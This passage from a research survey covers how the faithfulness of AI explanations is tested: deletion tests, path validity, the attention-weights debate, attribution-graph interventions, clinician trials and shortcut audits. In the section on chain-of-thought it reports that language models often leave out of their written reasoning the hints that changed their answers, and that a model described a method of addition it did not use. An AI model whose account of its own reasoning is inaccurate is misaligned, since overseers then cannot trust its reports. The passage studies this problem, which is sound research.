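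Averages over a long deletion sequence also obscure how little a recommendation may change when only the few films in a short explanation are deleted. In 2025 Mikhail Baklanov and colleagues proposed testing explanations of a fixed length, partly because earlier tests deleted fixed percentages of a user's history and mixed films that supported the recommendation with films that counted against it. Barkan and colleagues also ran these fixed-length tests. When they deleted SPINRec's top two films from MovieLens histories, the recommended film stayed in the top five for 97.5% of users with matrix factorisation, 90.3% with the autoencoder and 86.4% with the neural model. After four deletions, the figures were 91.1%, 68.7% and 63.7%. A message such as "we recommend this because you watched these two films" may name the two most influential films, but most users would have received much the same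 recommendation without them.

On Yahoo Music, four deletions were enough to push the item out of the top five for about half of the users.

A shortened history may not resemble any real user's, even though it is still a valid list of ones and zeros. This seems to affect the insertion scores. With only SPINRec's top two films in the history, the autoencoder gave the recommended film 3.6 times the score it had with the full history, and with the top four, 4.5 times. Perhaps the autoencoder spreads its predictions over fewer films when the history is short. MovieLens 1M includes only people who rated at least 20 films, so a two-film history is much shorter than those in the training data. Barkan and colleagues criticise the empty history as an unrealistic baseline for attribution, but they don't check whether the histories in their own tests are realistic. Deleting an equal number of random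 films would at least show how much of the effect comes from shortening the history.

### Checking whether the links in a path exist

Researchers who generate paths have often checked the facts in them instead of deleting inputs. Balloccu and colleagues define a "path faithfulness rate" for the first k links:

PFR@k = paths with no false link among the first k / all generated paths

They applied it to PLM, which generates paths as if they were sentences and may include links that do not exist. They had to rebuild PLM because its developers had not released the code.

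| Data | One link | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| LastFM | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

On MovieLens, only about one in six paths that were correct through the second link remained correct after the third. Because the third link leads to the recommended film, many explanations connected the film to an actor, director or other attribute that the graph does not record for it.

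Constrained decoding always raises the rate to 1 because it blocks any word that would create a false link. Its effect on recommendation quality is therefore more interesting.

| System | MovieLens, valid paths | MovieLens, NDCG | LastFM, valid paths | LastFM, NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM, unconstrained | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| PLM, constrained | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.28 |
| PEARLM, unconstrained | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
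| PEARLM, constrained | 1 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.59 |

Removing every false link left PLM's accuracy unchanged and lowered PEARLM's by 0.01, so the truth of the displayed facts seems to contribute little to recommendation quality. The models may still use the words in a path. For example, a director's name could make a model more likely to recommend a certain kind of film even when the link to that director is false.

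Despite its name, the rate measures only graph validity. A test of faithfulness would have to change something the path presents as a reason. For the path from *Alien* through Ridley Scott to *The Martian*, a developer could remove Scott's links from the graph and run the recommender again, then do the same for another director with as many links and compare the results. If *The Martian* kept its place without Scott's links, the displayed path was not necessary for the recommendation, although the model might have reached the film by another route.

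Validity is still worth having, particularly as most participants in a survey by Balloccu and colleagues failed to notice false links.

### Comparing paths with past purchases

In 2021 Zhu and colleagues argued that earlier path systems had largely neglected faithfulness. They objected that PGPR, the agent that walks through the graph, doesn't consider the individual user's behaviour when it chooses a path. This is somewhat overstated, since PGPR's network receives the user's embedding at every step, but its reward doesn't require the path to resemble the user's habits. Zhu and colleagues also criticised CAFE, a later system that builds a profile of each user to guide the search, because its neural modules leave the reasoning implicit.

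Their own system, LOGER, uses the weighted rules described earlier, such as the one about buying more products from the same brand. To test it, they sampled 50 users and about 1,000 paths from each user to products the user had already bought. They calculated how often each rule appeared in these paths and compared this with the rules in 20 displayed paths, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ)

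Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of rule i in the two sets of paths, and mᵢ is the average of pᵢ and qᵢ. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. If half of the past paths use the brand rule and the other half use a second rule, but all the displayed paths use the brand rule, the divergence is 0.31 with base-2 logarithms.

For mobile phone products, LOGER scored 0.47, compared with 0.56 for PGPR and 0.53 for KGAT, a graph-based recommender with attention. For groceries, LOGER scored 0.34, PGPR 0.42 and KGAT 0.39. Twenty people ranked the systems by how well the displayed paths matched past ones, and they also preferred LOGER on both collections.

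These results show that LOGER's paths resemble a user's past purchases, but they don't show whether the paths reflect the model's decisions. A recommender could offer everyone the same bestseller, attach paths drawn at random in the same proportions as each user's past ones, and get a near-perfect score. Because LOGER's ranking score includes the rule weights, a more direct test would be easy. A tester could set the brand rule's weight to zero and check whether the products explained by that rule fall in the ranking.

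### Comparing generated text with reviews

Many systems learn from customers' reviews to write free-text explanations of their recommendations. Their developers usually evaluate these explanations with scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases the output shares with a real review. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, object that a review contains a customer's opinion after the purchase, while an explanation should give the system's reason for the recommendation.

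The scores also compare meanings poorly. One example review praises the skyline view from a rooftop bar at sunset. A generated sentence about watching the sun go down from the top-floor lounge gets a BLEU score of 0 and a ROUGE score of 0.08, although it says nearly the same thing. BERTScore, which compares word embeddings, can instead be too high. It gives 0.94 to a scrambled, ungrammatical version of another review.

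Sani and colleagues' system, FIRE, uses a language model to extract customers' needs and products' features from past reviews, then groups them into clusters. A model made of many decision trees takes these clusters as inputs and predicts whether the user will like the item. SHAP identifies the most influential clusters, and the language model turns up to five of them into an explanation of 20 to 30 words.

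The share of distinct sentences among all the explanations may be the most revealing comparison. For hotels on TripAdvisor, it was 0.98 for real reviews and 0.99 for FIRE, but 0.08 for PETER and 0.05 for ERRA, two systems that learn from reviews. A share of 0.05 means about one distinct sentence for every twenty explanations. Stock phrases such as "the pool is nice" can hardly capture what led the model to each recommendation. Varied sentences can be unfaithful too, so a high share, such as the 0.97 for PRAG, which draws on retrieved reviews, does not show that the explanations are faithful.

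FIRE's other results are less conclusive. Sani and colleagues checked whether each explanation mentioned the same need and the same product feature as the customer's actual review. On TripAdvisor, FIRE matched the need in 56% of cases and the feature in 24%, compared with 46% and 22% for PRAG. On Yelp, the two systems tied on needs, and PRAG was slightly better on features. This measure still uses reviews as the standard, a practice Sani and colleagues criticise. The tone of FIRE's explanations matched the predicted rating well, but the language model's prompt includes that rating. None of the scores comes from changing an influential feature and checking whether the prediction changes. The recommender is also not a deep network, so its predictions are easier to explain with SHAP.

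*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) presents FAX, a method that tests written claims against the model. FAX splits a drafted explanation into separate claims and checks the uncertain ones by editing the input and running the model again. To check a claim that a shortage of iron led to a decision, for example, it changes the amount of iron in the input. It removes or rewrites claims that fail.

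The researchers tested FAX on three programs trained to play a survival game. A language model used each explanation to predict what the program would do in five altered situations, and the researchers then ran the program in those situations to check. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative, a dashboard of explanation tools, and 18% when the language model reflected on its own draft. Explanations from a language model without FAX's structured process scored 0.99 for fluency but only 0.14 for faithfulness, so fluency did not indicate faithfulness.

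Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The test is easier for an explanation that makes a few simple claims than for one that describes a broad strategy. Kim and colleagues also found that results on familiar tables of data can reflect general knowledge rather than the explanation's faithfulness. The same could happen with films, since anyone who knows that science-fiction fans tend to like *The Martian* can predict the recommendation without learning anything from the explanation.

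### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the view that attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions because the model computes them itself. They studied networks that read a text and then weighted its words by attention. The weights often correlated poorly with gradients and with the effects of deleting words. For many texts, they also found very different weights that led to almost the same prediction.

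For example, suppose *Alien* and *Blade Runner* would each add 3 points to a recommender's score before weighting, and their attention weights are 0.7 and 0.2. Together they contribute 2.7 points. Swapping the weights changes which film has the larger weight in the diagram, but the total contribution is still 2.7 points.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text, whereas a trained network has to compute all its weights with the same parameters. Finding other weights that give the same answer also doesn't prove that the network ignored its own. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to reproduce the original predictions with different attention, then used both sets of weights in a simpler classifier. The original weights helped that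 classifier more, so they contained information about which words mattered. On some datasets, however, a network with equal weights for all words performed about as well as one with learned attention, so the attention weights there can explain little.

Both sides can be right because they test different claims. An attention weight accurately describes how one layer mixed its inputs. A developer needs further evidence, such as a deletion test, to claim that the film with the thickest line mattered most to the recommendation. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith ran such a test on text classifiers in 2019. Larger weights tended to matter more, but Serrano and Smith could often set many of the largest to zero without changing the decision. When they ranked the weights using gradients instead of size, they could usually change the decision by removing fewer of them.

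A small attention weight doesn't show that the model ignored an input, either. In 2020 Danish Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers to give almost no attention to words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender to predict a person's occupation. An auditor who relied on the attention diagram would have missed the bias.

### Changing the features in an attribution graph

Researchers can test an attribution graph's predictions on the original language model. In the earlier example, a "space" feature contributed 4 of the 5.6 points of a later feature's activity. If the graph is right, switching off "space" should lower that activity to 1.6. If the activity falls only to 4, that would suggest that the graph overstates the link or that another part of the network has compensated.

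Anthropic's researchers tested many of their graphs in this way. Besides the experiment that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento", they studied how a model writes rhyming verse. The graph indicated that the model had activated features for "rabbit", a possible rhyme, before it began the line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the change affected the original model's output as the graph predicted.

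A successful intervention confirms a path but doesn't rule out others. The graph for the Dallas question contained a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the one through Texas. The researchers often pushed a feature to a negative multiple of its original activity instead of switching it off, which may put the network into a state that no ordinary text produces. The graph also treats the attention weights as fixed, while the real model recomputes them after a change, so the predicted and actual effects can differ.

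The same research compared a model's computation with the model's explanation of it. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the result, its answer described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Testers can find such discrepancies without access to a model's features. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

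*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts this kind of test to photographs. The researchers used image-editing software to remove one object from each of about 5,300 image–question pairs and gave both versions to eight models that can process images. They measured the change in the answer probabilities as

shift = ½ Σ |p(answer, original) − p(answer, edited)|

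If the probabilities of three answers go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 30%, 60% and 10%, the shift is 0.4. The score is the correlation, across all pairs, between the size of the shift and whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. A model can't get a good score by listing everything in the picture, because its mentions would then be unrelated to the shifts.

| Questions | Answer first, then explanation | Reasoning first, then answer |
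|---|---|---|
| General questions about photographs | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| Whether a photograph supports a statement | 0.264 | 0.129 |

These averages are low, since a correlation of 0.3 means the size of the shift accounts for only about 9% of the variation in whether the model mentioned the object. Explanations written after the answer scored higher for every model on both sets of questions, even though reasoning written beforehand has more opportunity to influence the answer.

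Noise may explain part of the gap. As a control, the researchers had the software re-create 500 photographs without removing anything and tested one model on them. When the model answered first, the average shift was 0.035, compared with 0.096 when an object was removed. When it reasoned first, the figures were 0.079 and 0.138, so the shift was more than half as large even with every object still there. Noise of that size would weaken any correlation between shifts and mentions.

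A simpler score missed most of these problems. It counts a failure only if removing an object changes the top answer and the explanation omits that object. Removing one object rarely changed the top answer, so the score averaged between 0.895 and 0.951.

In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) instead start from a model's explanation and edit the feature it cites. If the explanation for identifying a racket cites its strings, they replace the strings with a solid surface and ask again. The answer may stay the same if other evidence still supports it, but the new explanation must not mention strings. A language model judges whether both the answer and the explanation fit the edited picture. On 300 image–question pairs, the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 60% of the tests, and the weakest, Gemma 3 27B, passed 44%. With a different judge that also chose the edits, Gemini's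 pass rate fell to between 53% and 54%.

A model that still mentions strings may not have detected the edit, so the score mixes perception errors with unfaithful explanations. Ding and colleagues don't treat a pass as proof of faithfulness either, because it shows only that their edits revealed no inconsistency.

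## Experiments with people who see the explanations

Even a faithful explanation can fail if the doctor or film viewer misreads it, so researchers also test explanations on people. They measure whether people can predict the model's output, notice its errors, make better decisions, and feel informed. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Someone who learns that *Alien* counted towards the recommendation of *The Martian* may predict what deleting *Alien* would do and still choose a film they won't enjoy. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which how much people liked an explanation was unrelated to how well they could predict the model's output.

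### Predicting a classifier and noticing its errors

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on 950 crowdworkers, in 19 experiments with 50 people each. Two were heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and the other from BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. The other two came from ProtoPNet and a related model, ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

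In the main task, participants saw a photograph and the explanations for four possible classes, without the classes' names, and picked the class they thought was correct. For heatmaps, they also picked the class they thought the model had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Heatmaps | Found the model's choice, model right | Found the model's choice, model wrong | Found the correct class, model right | Found the correct class, model wrong |
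|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 69.2% | 53.6% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 50.4% | 30.0% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM, everyday objects | 48.0% | 35.6% | 51.2% | 30.0% |

When the bird classifier was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM's heatmaps identified the model's choice about twice as often as chance, but identified the correct species no more often than chance. The heatmap for the model's chosen class probably looked the most convincing whether or not the model was right. BagNet's low scores are more surprising, because it always chooses the class with the most strongly coloured heatmap, so participants only had to compare colours. Kim and colleagues suggest that the four maps looked too similar.

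In another task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the bird classifier's correct predictions and 67.2% of its wrong ones. With the other three methods, they believed between 53.6% and 62.8% of the wrong predictions. No group did the task without explanations, so these figures don't establish that the explanations led participants to believe wrong predictions.

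ProtoTree's explanations depend on people agreeing that two image patches look alike, but participants' similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's scores. Participants still rated their understanding of the methods between "fair" and "good", and the rating fell slightly after they learned how they had done. On average, they said they would give up explanations in a high-risk setting only for a model that was 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

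*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. It also objects that HIVE hid the scores that prototype models use, so participants didn't see the models' actual procedure. Some of the poor results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree may therefore come from the simplified display.

In 2022 Julien Colin, Thomas Fel and colleagues tested more directly whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's outputs. They showed people examples of the outputs with heatmaps, then asked them to predict the outputs for new images without heatmaps. The heatmaps helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that used the background to tell huskies from wolves, but didn't help them predict when a classifier of everyday photographs would fail.

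### Biased advice in a clinical trial

A trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a faulty model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read case descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

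Each clinician first assessed two cases without AI, and accuracy was 73.0%. They then assessed six cases with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common at that age.

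| Model | Change in accuracy, predictions only (95% CI) | Change in accuracy, predictions and heatmaps (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, the gain was 1.5 points larger for clinicians who saw heatmaps, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. With the biased model, the heatmap group did 2.3 points better (calculated before rounding), but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Heatmaps may have done slight harm, had no effect, or helped modestly. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would not have made up for the 11.3 points lost.

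To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician would have to notice that it highlighted bone, realise that bone density indicates age, and conclude that the model was diagnosing pneumonia from age. The testers in Adebayo's experiments with planted shortcuts had a similar problem when they didn't know what to look for.

Heatmaps can also confuse people when shown without the AI's diagnosis. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants generally became less accurate after seeing a heatmap, then improved again after seeing the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it.

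### Trials in which explanations helped

Several trials found that explanations improved decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. The explanations named features that dermatologists use and marked where those features appeared. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of moles classified correctly, rose from 79.9% with AI alone to 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

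All the participants used the AI first without explanations and then with them, on the same images. Practice may account for some of the improvement, although Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly. An earlier study by the same group had found no significant gain in accuracy. Participants in that study saw every explanation the model produced, including low-confidence ones, while those in the new study saw only the most confident. Chanda and colleagues think the extra information may have confused people.

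*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* compared separate groups of radiologists, which avoids the problem of repeated images. The radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% with a black-box AI and 83.8% with an explainable one, a difference of 4.7 points (95% CI 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. These averages imply that the share of healthy X-rays classified correctly rose from about 68% to 77%. In a companion experiment on manufacturing, explanations also increased the detection rate.

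Written explanations have had good results too. In a vignette experiment, physicians' diagnostic accuracy was 7.2% higher when a language model wrote out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* examined how people without medical training understand radiology reports. When both the reader and the AI were initially wrong, explanations of the AI's prediction moved readers towards the correct answer. Heatmaps in the *JAMA* trial did not help participants detect errors in this way.

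Some favourable results cover only correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found a benefit for doctors who don't specialise in reading X-rays. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI was right. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often improves their accuracy, so the result doesn't show what happens when the AI is wrong.

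Reviews of the literature differ in how positive they are. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 34 that examined decisions, 23 reported positive results, as did 24 of the 33 that examined trust. But the reviewers rated only 8 of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. Some had no comparison group, and the reviewers automatically rated studies with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk.

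*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of AI advice for clinicians, reports more mixed results. Explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and made it worse in 2. These counts weight small and large studies equally, so they can't be used to estimate the average effect. Ud Din and colleagues identify a possible pattern across types of explanation. Example-based and concept-based explanations were associated with better decisions in several studies. Attributions such as heatmaps more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear.

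### Over-reliance

An explanation can raise average accuracy without helping people distinguish good advice from bad. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation raises the share of its advice that doctors accept from 70% to 75%, for right and wrong advice alike. They then accept four more correct diagnoses and one more wrong one. If the AI is right in only 30 of the cases, they accept 1.5 more correct diagnoses and 3.5 more wrong ones.

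Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that a persuasive explanation can create, even in bad advice.

People also over-rely on advice that has no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions supposedly from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The problem also occurs with advice attributed to people. In *Do as AI say*, human experts wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate under both labels.

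A 2022 trial with 220 physicians in the United States compared two ways of explaining AI advice. Each physician received eight chest X-rays with simulated advice, which was correct in six cases. One group saw boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease.

| AI advice | Physicians' accuracy with boxes | Physicians' accuracy with a typical example |
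|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Only the difference with correct advice was statistically significant. Physicians who saw boxes also accepted the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. If both differences in the table are real, physicians make more correct diagnoses with the boxes as long as the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. A hospital could reasonably accept some additional over-reliance for that benefit if the added errors were no more dangerous than those the boxes prevented. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation, so the trial compared formats and didn't test whether physicians can use explanations produced by a real model.

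Kayser and colleagues used explanations from a real model. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays, most of whom were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI's diagnosis was correct in 70% of cases. Written explanations caused significant over-reliance on the AI, which decreased when participants also saw the heatmap. The combination was the most useful overall.

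Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, which is different from whether it was faithful. A correct explanation helped when the diagnosis was correct but misled people when the diagnosis was wrong. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly, and participants tended to agree with the AI. A poor explanation of a wrong diagnosis made the error easier to notice. Improving all the explanations could therefore make over-reliance worse.

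Recent experiments have found little sign that explanations help people tell correct advice from wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on how often people followed the advice didn't differ measurably between correct and wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI, largely when it was wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed.

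Explanations can also increase confidence without improving accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had people answer difficult questions alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation as well. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation added, while confidence rose. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so following it more often would have improved many participants' accuracy.

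### Designs that reduced over-reliance

Some designs make people think about a case before they accept the AI's answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, in which people made their own decision first, waited for the AI's suggestion, or clicked to request it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so choosing a design by user satisfaction might rule out the most effective one.

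Explanations can also work if they make the answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance in difficult mazes, where finding a route takes effort but checking a highlighted one is easy. A heatmap on an X-ray rarely makes checking this easy, because a doctor who sees a bright area over the lung still has to interpret that part of the image.

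*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* found that one type of explanation helped radiologists detect local errors when they assessed how far a cancer had spread, because it let them verify individual lesions. It didn't help them evaluate the logic the AI used to combine the lesions into a cancer stage.

### Persuading users and helping them choose

Recommender companies may benefit from an explanation that persuades people to watch a film they won't like. To separate persuasion from help, researchers ask users to rate an item twice:

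difference = rating based on the explanation − rating based on fuller information

If a user rates *The Martian* 4.5 after reading the explanation and 3 after watching the film, the difference is 1.5, which means the explanation made the film seem better than the user found it. A difference of 0 means the explanation gave the user an accurate impression.

In 2005 Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney used this test on book recommendations. A histogram of similar people's ratings, which Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl had found the most compelling explanation five years earlier, led people to overestimate the books. Keywords from the books' descriptions gave them a more accurate impression.

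Later research also found that social information persuades people more than it informs them. In *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), social explanations shown with basic information about a musician gave users only limited help in predicting how much they would like the music. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) found contradictory results across studies of persuasion, but the explanations that did persuade people mainly used social information, such as other users' ratings.

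Averages can hide errors in this kind of test. *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023) compared ratings based on an explanation with ratings based on a full description. The average difference was −0.1 overall, but 0.2 in one of the two domains and −0.3 in the other, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. The average absolute difference would avoid this problem. Ratings based on a full description are also only a substitute for ratings made after trying the item.

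Recommenders could also give reasons against an item. When *Why should I not follow you?* (2020) tested this, 45% of participants changed their choice after seeing the reasons against. Most also found the recommendations more convincing when the system mentioned drawbacks. These results show that the reasons influenced people, but not that they led to better choices.

### Can users tell when a path is false?

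Balloccu and colleagues surveyed 164 people about path explanations before they built PEARLM, the recommender that allows only real links. Participants received an invented viewing history and rated explanations of film recommendations from 1 to 3. Some explanations consisted only of "because you watched" and a film title. Others gave a path between the watched film and the recommended one, such as a shared actor, and some of these paths contained false links. The researchers warned one group that explanations might contain errors.

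| Explanation | Transparency, unwarned | Trust, unwarned | Transparency, warned | Trust, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Because you watched" | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| True path | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.16 | 1.72 |
| False path | 2.00 | 1.51 | 1.98 | 1.39 |

Unwarned participants rated false paths as more transparent than "because you watched" but less trustworthy. Warned participants rated false paths no higher on either measure. These results contradict Balloccu and colleagues' own statement that people generally rated paths higher on both transparency and trust, whether the paths were true or false.

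The warning didn't help people find the errors. Only 13.3% of warned participants identified real errors, compared with 33.3% of unwarned participants. Warned participants also reported errors in true paths more often (22.0% compared with 10.7%). Balloccu and colleagues describe the warned participants as more sceptical, but they were more likely to object to a true path than to a false one.

The researchers wrote the true paths by hand and used PLM to generate the false ones, so differences in wording may have affected the ratings. Detecting a false link also requires knowing who acted in or directed a film, and the invented histories may have included films participants had never seen. People might be better at detecting false links in explanations based on their own histories.

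### From test cases to practice

Crowdworkers are useful for testing whether a display is understandable, but they lack the knowledge that experts use to question an explanation. HIVE's participants were not bird experts and spent an average of 7 to 14 minutes on a study. Someone who uses a system every day may learn when its explanations are misleading, or may stop looking at them, and one short session can't show which.

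Vignette experiments test people with medical expertise but leave out much of a clinician's work. The clinicians in the *JAMA* trial couldn't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. Half of the AI predictions they saw came from biased models, and in Dratsch's experiment 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. If errors are rarer in practice, clinicians may be less alert to them. But clinicians may also discover a persistent bias after seeing dozens of patients, which is hard to do in three cases. The losses in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how large the losses would be in a hospital.

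Researchers also usually choose the images in advance. Chanda and colleagues used only lesions that had been biopsied, whereas most lesions in a clinic are plainly harmless. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people took their own ultrasound scans of the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before AI assistance and 69.2% accurate after it. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who took the scans, a source of error that experiments with prepared images exclude.

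Studies closer to practice have rarely measured the effect of explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans taken at the point of care. Two gave explanations to clinical users, and none tested whether the users understood them or changed a decision because of them.

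## Audits of classifiers and recommenders in real use

Aside from experiments with planted faults and test subjects, visual explanations have most clearly succeeded in exposing classifiers that worked for the wrong reasons. In every case, researchers needed further tests to confirm what they suspected from the pictures.

### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

Heatmaps revealed that a classifier was recognising horses by a copyright tag. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, who described the case in full in 2019, were studying a standard collection of internet photographs in which about one horse picture in five had the same tag near the bottom. The classifier, an older design rather than a deep network, did well on the test photographs because many of them also had the tag, so the problem didn't show in its accuracy. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a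 class score back through the model and divides it among the pixels, and found that much of the score fell on the tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when they deleted the tag, and it labelled a picture of a sports car "horse" when they pasted the tag onto it.

They also used software to group the heatmaps of all the horse pictures by similarity. Heatmaps with a bright spot on the tag formed their own groups, so nobody had to suspect the tag in advance. That is an advantage over inspecting heatmaps one at a time, which rarely helped testers in the planted-shortcut experiments when they didn't know what to look for. But the grouping depends on the shortcut appearing in similar places in many images.

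During the pandemic, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often taking the COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another. Any difference between the sources then predicts the label. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks on such data and found that they were almost perfect on new X-rays from the same sources but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. To find out why, they made heatmaps, which highlighted the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right, the borders of the image, and areas that vary with the patient's position, such as the shoulders. They then edited the images and found, for example, that swapping the letters between X-rays with and without COVID-19 shifted the networks' scores. They had built these networks to resemble ones that other groups had published, so the study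 doesn't show that any hospital was using a model with the same fault.

In 2025 Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues found similar faults in networks trained without class labels, which developers reuse as the first stage of many classifiers. One was PubMedCLIP, trained on medical images and their captions. When the researchers examined why it gave two chest X-rays similar embeddings, the explanation highlighted text printed on both. A COVID-19 classifier built on these embeddings looked accurate overall but raised far more false alarms on images from one data source. The researchers also examined a model for spotting defective products, which appeared, from the explanations, to rely on very fine detail in the pixels. They tested this by changing the software that shrinks the images before analysis, as a factory could do in a routine update. The change removed much of the fine detail, and the model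 missed many more defects.

DeGrave, Lee and colleagues have also audited five classifiers of skin lesions, some from smartphone apps. They trained a generative network to alter a photograph until the classifier's answer changed, then asked dermatologists to describe the difference. The classifiers responded to the pigment patterns that doctors look for, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Each altered photograph is already a kind of test because it changes the classifier's output, but it usually differs from the original in several ways. An auditor who suspects the colour balance would therefore need a version in which only that differs.

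Researchers seldom publish searches that found nothing, so these successes can't show how often explanations miss a shortcut.

### The reasons TikTok gives its users

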